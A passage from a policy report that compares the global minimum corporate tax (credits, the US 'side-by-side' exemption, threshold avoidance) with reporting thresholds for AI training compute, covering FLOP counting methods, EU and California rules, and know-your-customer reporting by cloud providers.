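Estimates of how much the tax reduces profit shifting come from models, because Contreras and colleagues did not measure it. The OECD (2026) predicts that under the present rules, profit shifting will be 22.6–44.6% lower and corporate tax revenue 3.2–5.4% higher than if no country had adopted the minimum tax, though the full effect may take time. The extra revenue would be worth $91–155 billion a year, according to EY.

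The model predicts that profit shifting will fall but not end, because differences in tax rates will remain. The OECD expects the gaps between countries' effective rates to narrow by 19–25%. A company can still save tax by moving profits from a country that taxes them at 25% to one that taxes them at 15%.

Boukal and colleagues made a more detailed forecast for Slovakia. They applied the new rules to the tax returns, accounts and confidential country-by-country reports of every multinational active there in 2020. Slovak corporate tax revenue would rise by about 4%, or €117 million. Of this, €53 million would come from top-up taxes and €64 million from ordinary tax on profits that companies no longer shifted abroad. Only 73 multinationals would owe Slovakia's domestic top-up tax, and three of them would pay 75% of it.

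By one estimate, the minimum tax will affect 49% of the profits that companies had been shifting out of Slovakia. This figure is the share of shifted profit that the rules cover, not a forecast of how much shifting will fall. Much of the rest goes to a few EU countries that have adopted the minimum tax themselves. The estimate also leaves out new ways companies might respond. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that some companies are already restructuring.

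### Credits in place of low rates

Governments that can no longer attract large companies with a rate below 15% can give money back in other ways. How well this works depends on how the rules classify the payment, which determines who keeps most of the money. An ordinary tax credit reduces the tax a company has paid and so lowers its effective rate. A refundable credit, which the government pays out in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it, counts as extra income.

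For example, a group with €100 million of profit, €15 million of tax and the same €20 million exclusion as before might receive a €5 million research credit from the government. If the credit is ordinary, it cuts the tax to €10 million and the effective rate to 10%. This triggers a top-up of 5% on €80 million, so the group loses €4 million of the €5 million credit. If the credit is refundable, the tax stays at €15 million and the group's income rises to €105 million. The effective rate is then 14.3%, and the top-up is only about €0.6 million.

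The January 2026 package of changes to the minimum tax added a third, even more generous treatment. Companies may add certain credits back to the tax they have paid, which brings the effective rate in the example back to 15%.

| Treatment of a €5 million credit | Tax counted (€ million) | Profit counted (€ million) | Effective rate | Top-up (€ million) | Credit the group keeps (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
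| Ordinary credit | 10 | 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Refundable credit | 15 | 105 | 14.3% | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Credit under the 2026 rule, within the cap | 15 | 100 | 15% | 0 | 5.0 |

The 2026 rule covers incentives tied to a company's spending or to the quantity of goods it produces. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, the annual cap is 5.5% of the company's payroll or of the depreciation of its tangible assets in the country, whichever is higher. A company can instead choose a cap of 1% of the value of those assets for five years. To keep the whole €5 million under the main cap, the group in the example would need annual payroll or depreciation of about €91 million.

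Governments began redesigning their incentives before this rule existed. Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among those that introduced or changed credits to get the favourable treatment. Singapore announced further changes of this kind in its 2026 budget. Bermuda passed a law on tax credits in 2025, the same year as its 15% tax. One credit is mainly for multinational insurers and depends on their staff and spending on the island. A company there can have an official tax rate of 15% and get part of the tax back.

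Older incentives have mostly survived as well. Many countries tax income from patents at a reduced rate, and few changed that rate between 2020 and 2024, although the top-up tax can now cancel the benefit. Some governments are also considering concessions that the minimum tax calculation does not cover, such as lower personal income tax for highly qualified employees.

Replacing zero tax rates on patent income with research credits should reduce the shifting of profits on paper, even if governments give up as much revenue as before. Companies must do research to get the credit, but they could get the zero rate by doing little more than changing their address. However, competition through credits favours rich countries. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) points out that many developing countries cannot afford to pay refundable credits. The original rules gave these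 countries a reason to stop offering ordinary tax breaks, since the top-up tax would have recovered most of the money. Under the 2026 rule, companies may again press them to offer such breaks.

### The exemption for American companies

The United States helped negotiate the 2021 agreement but never adopted its rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. The administration objected mainly to the undertaxed profits rule, which would have let other countries tax American companies on profits earned outside those countries. Congress then drafted a tax on American income flowing to countries that applied the rule to American companies. It dropped the draft in June 2025, after the G7 governments agreed to treat American companies separately.

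On 5 January 2026, the 147 members of the OECD's negotiating forum approved the "side-by-side" package. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, a group whose ultimate parent company is in a country with a qualifying tax system may choose to owe no top-up under the parent-country rule or the undertaxed profits rule. The exemption covers the group's operations at home and abroad, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The group still owes any domestic top-up taxes, so an American company with low-taxed profits in Jersey pays Jersey's top-up, just as a German company does.

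The exemption depends on where a group's ultimate parent is based. A German group's American subsidiary does not qualify, and neither do the foreign companies that the subsidiary owns. American groups remain under the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

Any country may apply for the same treatment, but so far only the United States has it. Wolters Kluwer lists the main conditions. The country must have an official corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax of at least 15% on a substantial part of its large companies' domestic income. It must also tax their foreign profits and give credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes. Finally, there must be no material risk that the companies' effective rate falls below 15%, at home or abroad. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for tax transparency, doubts that the United States meets this last condition, given the tax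 breaks Congress passed in 2025.

The American minimum tax on foreign profits is also weaker than the global one. It applies to a company's average foreign tax rate rather than the rate in each country. If an American group earns $100 million in a country with no corporate tax and another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%, its average rate is 14%, just enough to avoid the American tax. Under the global rules, it could owe as much as $15 million on the untaxed profit. If all its foreign profit were untaxed abroad, it would pay about 12.6% of that profit to the United States.

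### Whether the exemption saved the agreement

Under the package, governments gave up the right to collect tax from American groups on profits that other countries had undertaxed. American companies still have to pay domestic top-up taxes, which are part of the global rules, so Scott Bessent overstated the concession when he described the package as a "historic victory" that exempted them from the global minimum tax (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*). Tax Justice Network's *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms* also overstates it, by accusing governments of giving up the right to tax businesses within their own borders, which they kept.

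Bruegel, an economic research institute in Brussels, argues that the package saved the agreement. Governments faced an American threat of heavy taxes on their investors, and the whole system could have collapsed. Instead, all 147 members kept the shared rules, forms and exchange of information. Most low-tax countries already had a domestic top-up tax, so the exemption protects little of what American companies earn there. Countries have also continued to join. Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*).

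There is a case that the package hollowed out the agreement. American groups make up nearly a quarter of the companies that the minimum tax covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026), and the backstop no longer applies to any of them. Other large countries may ask for the same exemption, and Koch and colleagues note that Brazil already has. European companies also compete with American ones that can still average their tax rates across countries.

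Tax Justice Network also complained that governments had agreed to the exemption without publishing an estimate of its cost. The OECD's July forecast takes the exemption into account but gives only the total revenue that remains. That total is lower than the earlier forecast of $155–192 billion a year, but the OECD also changed its data and model, so the difference does not show what the exemption cost.

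Zorka Milin, a co-director of the FACT Coalition, takes a position between the two. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* quotes Milin as saying that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax.

The outcome depends largely on whether havens keep their domestic top-up taxes. For an American company with profits in the Cayman Islands, which have no such tax, the exemption removes the only two rules under which another country could have collected the top-up. It also weakens the incentive that led havens to adopt the tax. A haven that stops taxing American companies may now save them money and attract more of them, whereas the revenue it gives up by not taxing German companies goes to Germany.

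A haven can't easily make this offer to American companies alone. Wolters Kluwer reports that the OECD forum plans further work to deny recognition to domestic top-up taxes that apply only under certain conditions. A haven with mostly American clients could still repeal its tax altogether. The forum has promised to review by 2029 how the two systems work together and to fix any substantial problems, but changing the exemption would again require American agreement.

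## Counting training compute and setting the reporting threshold

A government needs a figure for a training run's computation before it can apply a reporting threshold, just as a tax office needs a figure for profit before it can apply the 15% minimum rate. The laws now in force express computation in FLOP, with thresholds such as 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros). Because no meter records the total, developers estimate it from either the hardware they used or the size of the model and its training data.

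### Two ways to count

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieved. For example, if a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40%, the run uses about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

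20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Suppose the same run trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the software uses about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's output, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

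6 × 400 billion × 25 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two estimates are rarely this close. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that 23 pairs of estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research found differences of up to a factor of two.

Some of the difference comes from the inputs. The hardware method requires the utilisation, typically between 20% and 60%, and the right peak speed. The same chip does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak speed can double the count. The method works for any training technique and reveals little about the model's design. However, it can't separate different kinds of work on the same chips, and it misses computation on hardware the developer doesn't control, such as when the developer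 pays to use another company's model to write training data.

The model-size method lets a developer count each stage of training separately, but requires disclosing the number of parameters and the amount of data, which many companies treat as trade secrets. The simple formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. If the model in the example used only 100 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, the total would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Training on long texts adds computation that the formula leaves out, but usually not much. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

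A factor of 1.4 matters only when a run is close to the threshold. For example, a run might come to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the other, on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, which would also help regulators spot false reports. Regulators would then compare the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) with the threshold. In this example, the mean is just over 10²⁵. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead let developers choose either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer close to the threshold can therefore choose the method that gives the lower figure.

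### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and could pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence.

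These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU amended the act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules on other kinds of AI system. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

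The act regulates companies that offer models on the EU market, so the notices don't cover every large training run. The Commission also relies heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament who want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about compute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety procedures and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. All developers above the compute threshold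 must report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar definitions but gives developers less time to report an incident. Neither state requires developers to give notice when they start a large run.

The example run, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is six times the EU's threshold but below both states' thresholds. A developer could therefore have to notify the EU of a training run in California that California law doesn't cover.

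The United States has no federal requirement to report training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Three proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news site Transformer: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

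### Disputes over what counts

The formulas are easy to apply once a developer knows which computation to include. Most of the computation used to go into one long pass over human-written text. Developers now also train models on text from other models and on the model's own attempts at problems, and they may combine several models into one.

The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which only computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material tailored to the model's current state would count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count nearly all the computation a developer uses on a project, because they expect developers to move work into any exempt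 category.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Does not count if other models could reuse the data | Counts, unless others made the data freely available |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new model | Does not count | Does not count, though some of the teacher's later work does | Counts, unless others made the teacher freely available |
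| Experiments and discarded versions | Generally do not count | Do not count | Count |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Does not count, because it changes no parameters | Does not count if it only reduces risk |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The attempts can take far more computation than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the games, because they depended on what the system had learned so far and would have been of little use for training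 a different model.

Distillation, which trains a new model on a teacher's outputs, is harder to settle. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of another of its models, R1, but left out R1's cost. Because R1 was itself built on an early version of V3, only its additional training was missing from the figure. But a developer could exploit the same loophole by using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases and 9 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model that learns from it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total.

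The exemption is practical because a developer that uses another company's model in training usually can't find out how much computation went into that model. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate in such cases and exempt models and data that anyone can download for free. They would not exempt material the developer had released within, say, the previous six months, because it could otherwise publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart the count from zero.

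Modified models raise a similar problem. If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission adds the extra compute to the model's total. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example run, a third is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use about twice the EU's reporting threshold without taking on those duties.

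Neither counting method covers the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Many models now give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a company can get better results from a smaller model by using more computation each time someone uses it. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out because it happens after training and someone other than the developer often controls it. They would include it when a developer uses the same techniques to produce training material.

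Similar arguments over classification arise in tax. Exempting a teacher model's training gives developers a reason to move computation into the teacher, much as the Savings Directive gave savers a reason to exchange bonds for shares by covering only interest. A developer that describes a large run as an exploratory experiment would be like a company that calls itself active under the CRS to avoid naming its owners. The classification of tax credits raises a similar problem under the minimum tax.

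These parallels are inferences, but Casper and colleagues do borrow from financial accounting. They want developers to file itemised reports that give reasons for each estimate and exemption. An auditor could then question a doubtful classification, which isn't possible if the developer reports only a total. This adds paperwork, which Erben and colleagues would limit by letting developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the computation.

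### Companies just below €750 million

The €750 million revenue threshold for the minimum tax comes from an earlier reporting rule. Since 2016, multinational groups of that size have had to give tax authorities a confidential report on their revenue, profit, tax and staff in each country. The OECD expected the threshold to exempt 85–90% of multinational groups but cover about 90% of corporate tax revenue. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) cites a recent estimate that companies above the threshold account for about 95% of the profits shifted to havens.

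A threshold can therefore leave out most companies and still cover most of the problem, if the problem is concentrated in the largest ones. Even so, Haufler and Kato (2024), in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, calculate that multinationals outside the minimum tax earn more than €300 billion in profits. AI risks may be less concentrated, since some specialised systems can be dangerous with relatively little training compute.

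Some companies seem to stay below the threshold on purpose. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) compares the distribution of companies' revenues before and after reporting began. By 2018, the number of companies with revenue just under €750 million had risen by more than 20%, as would be expected if companies were avoiding the reports. The published version, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hugger, 2024), estimates that there were about 28% more companies than expected between 90% and 100% of the threshold, with a wide margin of error of roughly 8% to 47%.

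The increase was larger among private companies and those that had avoided tax more aggressively, which fits deliberate avoidance because these companies had more to lose from reporting. Some companies were below the threshold for other reasons. For instance, the revenue of the Taiwanese electronics maker HTC fell from more than twice the threshold to 93% of it after the company sold a large part of its business to Google. Another study found no significant effect, but Hugger suggests this is because it looked at too wide a range of revenues, since the companies cluster very close to the threshold.

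Researchers have found similar behaviour elsewhere. In Japan, both companies and individuals understated their income to avoid having it published, and in Australia unusually many companies had incomes just below the level at which the government publishes tax data. Thai corporate groups responded to a tax break for small companies by moving profit into affiliates that qualified. The €750 million threshold is harder to avoid in this way because it applies to the whole group's revenue.

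Hugger's results suggest that most companies near the threshold did not change their revenue to avoid it. Even a 28% increase in a narrow revenue band involves few companies, and they are the smallest the rule was meant to reach, so the loss of information was probably modest. Covered companies' effective tax rates also rose by about one percentage point, which suggests the reports had some effect despite the avoidance.

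There seems to be no comparable estimate for the minimum tax, which only took effect in 2024. Companies now have more reason to stay below the threshold, since crossing it can mean extra tax as well as a report. But the minimum tax is harder to avoid because it depends on revenue over four years, so a single low year is not enough. The duty to report depends only on the previous year's revenue, so a company might escape it by delaying a few sales until January.

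The period a test covers can matter as much as the amount. For example, the CRS exemption for small, older company accounts depends on the balance on a single day. The EU's count for AI models is harder to manipulate through timing because it adds up computation over the model's whole life. Splitting one long run into three shorter ones does not reset the count, as long as the same developer does all three.

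### Whether AI developers stay below the threshold

There is no good evidence on whether AI developers limit their training runs to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues considered one possible method, combining a large model with several slightly smaller ones so that much of the computation is not counted, but had seen no sign that developers would widely use it for this purpose.

That is little evidence of what developers do. Hugger could study thousands of companies with published accounts, but few models come near 10²⁵ FLOP and most developers don't publish their training compute. A developer may also stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money or finding a more efficient method. Even a complete list of training runs might be too short to distinguish these cases from attempts to avoid reporting.

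The tax results give some idea of which developers would be tempted to stay below the threshold. A leading developer whose runs are dozens of times larger than the threshold would have to give up most of its model's performance to do so. A smaller developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get below it by training on 10% less data, and would probably lose very little performance. If developers behave like the companies in Hugger's study, most avoidance will come from runs just above the threshold, and developers will still report the largest runs. This inference holds only if developers can't hide large amounts of computation in exempt categories.

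Governments may also react to a threshold. In Haufler and Kato's model of the minimum tax, a rate of about 15–16% leads havens to charge large companies the minimum and keep lower rates for smaller ones, as Ireland and Hungary have done. A country that wanted to attract AI developers could similarly apply an international rule to large runs and impose no conditions on runs just below the threshold.

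### Why a fixed threshold becomes outdated

A fixed threshold in euros becomes stricter over time because inflation pushes more companies above it. The change is slow, and €750 million of revenue still indicates a large company. A fixed threshold in FLOP becomes outdated much faster, for two reasons that have opposite effects.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and better methods halve the requirement each year. After two years it would need only 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, and soon afterwards a developer could train an equally dangerous model without reporting it. The EU would have to lower its threshold to keep covering the same ability.

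Second, developers have been using four to five times as much computation each year for their largest models. As chips get cheaper, many companies can afford runs that only the leaders could manage a few years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are not close to the most advanced. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at various dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25, which a regulator could examine closely, to 2,007, which it could not.

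Erben and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that the existing threshold covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. The EU had not made the change by early December 2026.

Whether the proposal is right depends on the threshold's purpose. The threshold should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to see what the leading developers are doing, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to find every model with a given dangerous ability. Raising it to 10²⁶ would also help only for a while, because the largest runs become ten times bigger in about a year and a half at the growth rate that Erben and colleagues use.

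Their main argument also concerns evaluating models, which takes much more time and expertise than reading a two-page notice. An international reporting system could keep a low threshold for notices and reserve evaluations for larger runs or more worrying models. This is an inference, because sources on AI thresholds mostly treat notices and evaluations together.

### Ways to update the threshold

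The most obvious remedy is regular review. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, along with continuous monitoring by a permanent expert body. Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three or six months. The Commission can already change the EU threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

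Frequent changes to the threshold make planning difficult, since a training run can last several months and the rules may change before it finishes. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range they expect for future thresholds. Judging by the tax record, updating the threshold too slowly is a greater problem for an international agreement. The €750 million figure has not changed since 2016, and the OECD took nine years to publish its first major revision of the CRS. If every change to a FLOP threshold needed the consent of all member states, the threshold would probably be out of date most of the time. The members could instead agree in advance on who may change it and by how much.

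Governments could make the threshold adjust automatically by tying it to the largest known run. If they set it at a tenth of that run, and the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would have to report anything above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but a run just above the threshold would fall below it once someone trained a somewhat larger model than the current largest, even though the smaller model's capabilities had not changed. Leading developers could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced an enormous run would raise it for everyone, and a secret run would leave it too low.

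The threshold could also be set in dollars. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, which would put the example run at around $43 million. But the same computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so a dollar threshold would need adjusting too. Developers would also have to agree on whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Casper and colleagues prefer separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. A developer can keep its costs down by training on machine-generated data, which takes a lot of computation, or keep its compute down by paying people to write the data, but doing both would be hard.

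Governments could apply the test to the company instead of the model, as the minimum tax does. A threshold on a company's total yearly spending on AI development would avoid most arguments about where one run ends and another begins, and auditors already check company accounts. It would also cover a developer that split its work among many small models. California's revenue test works less well, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has much revenue. A spending threshold would cover such a company, but it would also cover some that spend heavily on harmless products and miss a small team that found a much cheaper method.

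Regulators also need the power to designate individual models below the threshold. The Commission can treat a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they argue for a higher threshold, since the Commission could still designate a small but dangerous model. However, the Commission has to know about the model first, just as tax offices needed a suspect before they could use exchange on request.

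Designation is therefore a poor substitute for automatic reports, though it can supplement them. The case for raising the EU threshold is weaker for notices than for evaluations, because if a run were no longer reported, the Commission would have to find out about it some other way before it could designate the model.

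## Who should report a training run, and whose run it is

Both ways of counting training compute depend on figures that the developer holds, and the EU's AI Act relies on the developer to report them. The developer is much like a self-employed taxpayer who reports their own income. Automatic exchange of bank data works better because banks report on their customers. In AI, the closest equivalents to banks are the companies that supply developers with chips, buildings, electricity and computing time.

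### Looking for the bank

A useful reporter has to know who is using computing power, and roughly how much, without reading the developer's code. It also helps if there are few firms of its kind, because a government can then supervise all of them. The table compares five candidates. The entries on server sellers, landlords and power suppliers are inferences from how those businesses work.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it gains or loses by reporting | How many firms |
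|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Who ordered the chips, and how many | May lose buyers who want secrecy, but can show that it obeyed export rules | Very few |
| Server sellers | Where the machines went and how they are wired together | May lose buyers to less careful resellers | A few large manufacturers and many resellers |
| Cloud providers | The customer, the hours of chip use and the broad type of work | May lose customers to providers with no duty to report | Few at the largest scale |
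| Data-centre landlords | The tenant, the space and the power supply | May lose a tenant that fills much of the building | Many, though few have room for the largest runs |
| Power suppliers | How much electricity the site uses, and when | Little to lose, because a data centre can't easily move | Few for each site, but very many worldwide |

Chip manufacturers are the easiest to supervise, since TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), a US rule, already requires them to vet new customers before supplying advanced chips and to report more closely on customers who might divert them. But TSMC usually sells to a chip designer such as Nvidia, which resells the chips, so TSMC may never learn who trains a model with them.

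Power suppliers have the opposite problem, because they know where the electricity goes but not what it is used for. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a run on 20,000 chips draws 30 megawatts. The electricity company would certainly notice that, but its meter readings are much the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. A landlord knows a little more, but if the tenant is a cloud company, the landlord may not know who that company's customers are.

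Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, are the closest equivalent to banks. They know their customers and meter each one's use for billing.

### Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require compute providers to check customers much as banks do. They based the idea on rules against money laundering; the comparison with tax reporting is this report's inference. Before a customer could use more than a set amount of computing, the provider would have to establish its legal identity, directors and beneficial owners, and ask what the computing was for. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would only run finished models but appeared to be training one.

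The provider could estimate a run's computing from its bills, because cloud companies charge by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour). The example run in the previous section comes to 43.2 million chip-hours. The bill doesn't show the chips' utilisation, but at the usual 20–60% the total would be between 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the lower figure is about three times the EU's threshold.

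A bill can't show whether the customer did one large run, ten small ones or no training at all. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that providers could probably tell training from other work using technical data they mostly already have. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't currently check finer details, such as what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. This limit matters less for reporting than it would for safety rules, because a basic report needs only the customer, the place, the dates and the approximate amount of computing.

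The two proposals differ in how this information would be used. Egan and Heim would have providers report only customers who fit the government's "high-risk" profile, for instance because the source of their money is unclear. This resembles a bank's report of a suspicious payment, whereas reports under the CRS don't depend on suspicion. Heim and colleagues would also use providers' records to confirm that developers had declared runs above a threshold, which is closer to how a tax office uses bank data.

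Customers could try to stay below the threshold by dividing their work. After banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, Americans split theirs into smaller ones, until the law made this an offence. A developer could divide a project of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP among seven accounts, each of which would stay under 10²⁵. A single run is hard to divide because the chips need fast connections to one another, but a developer could rent computing separately for generating data or training a teacher model. Egan and Heim want each provider to look for customers with several accounts and to share information with other providers. American competition law may restrict such sharing.

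The CRS suggests a way round that problem, although neither proposal makes the comparison. Banks don't need to consult each other about a Danish customer, because the Danish tax office receives all their reports and can add them up. If cloud providers reported customers at a tenth of the developer's own threshold, a regulator could add up those reports too, though it would still have to recognise that the seven accounts had the same owner.

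Providers have little to gain from checking and reporting on their customers. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. After the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports from banks rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Checks on bank customers have since become expensive. Financial firms worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden in AI, since only a few providers have enough chips for the largest runs and only a few customers can pay for them. This is plausible if the reporting threshold is high, but less so if it is low enough to catch projects that have been split up.

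A provider may also fear losing customers to foreign competitors. Heim and colleagues warn that without agreement among many countries, AI work could move to places with weaker oversight. But a cloud company keeps its leverage over a customer throughout the contract because it can cut off access at any time, whereas a chip maker can't take back chips it has shipped.

### What became of the American plan

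President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted part of this approach. Cloud providers were to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to add American customers, because a dangerous model could just as well come from a domestic developer. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department issued a final rule.

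Customer checks have since returned through export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the conditions include know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access. The export rules have a narrower purpose than Biden's order, under which the government would have learned about powerful models trained by customers from any foreign country. They are meant to keep computing power from particular countries.

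### Developers that own their data centres

All these proposals work best when the developer and the cloud provider are separate companies, and at the largest scale they often aren't. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. If a cloud company trains its own model, a rule that makes it report on its customers either doesn't cover the run or makes the company report on itself. Reporting by investment firms in the Isle of Man had the same weakness if the firms belonged to the families whose money they held.

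Egan and Heim left the treatment of in-house computing open for further research. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. That would close the legal gap, but the report would still come from the company under scrutiny, although falsifying it might require cooperation between staff in the department that trains models and the one that runs the machines.

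The problem is milder when a developer works closely with a separate compute provider, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic has with Amazon and Google, because the provider keeps its own accounts and bills the developer. But a provider that depends on one developer for much of its business has more to lose from an unwelcome report than a bank with thousands of depositors has from reporting one of them.

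Even when a developer owns everything, its suppliers know what they sold to it. The chip maker knows how many chips it delivered, the builder knows the size of the hall, and the electricity company knows the load. A regulator can use these records of capacity to calculate an upper limit on the developer's computing. If a developer owns 20,000 of the chips in the example and runs them all year at 40% of peak speed, they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A declared run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ accounts for a quarter of that. The rest may have gone to experiments and answering users' questions, or to an undeclared run. The regulator would have to ask the developer, and might have to inspect the site, but it would know how much computing needed an explanation.

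This works only if the regulator knows about all the chips. A developer could leave some out of its accounts or buy them through another company.

### A register of chips

A register would record who owns each AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a worldwide register in a plan for governments to halt training above a set limit. The plan also has checks on buyers and a "chain of custody" that follows chips from one owner to the next. It is much more ambitious than reporting, but a reporting system could use the same records.

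They also explicitly compare rules on who may use computing with the tax code. Checks before a customer gets access are like the tax that employers withhold from wages, and later reviews of computing records and supply chains are like tax audits. The comparison is with tax enforcement in general, so the lessons from automatic exchange remain an inference.
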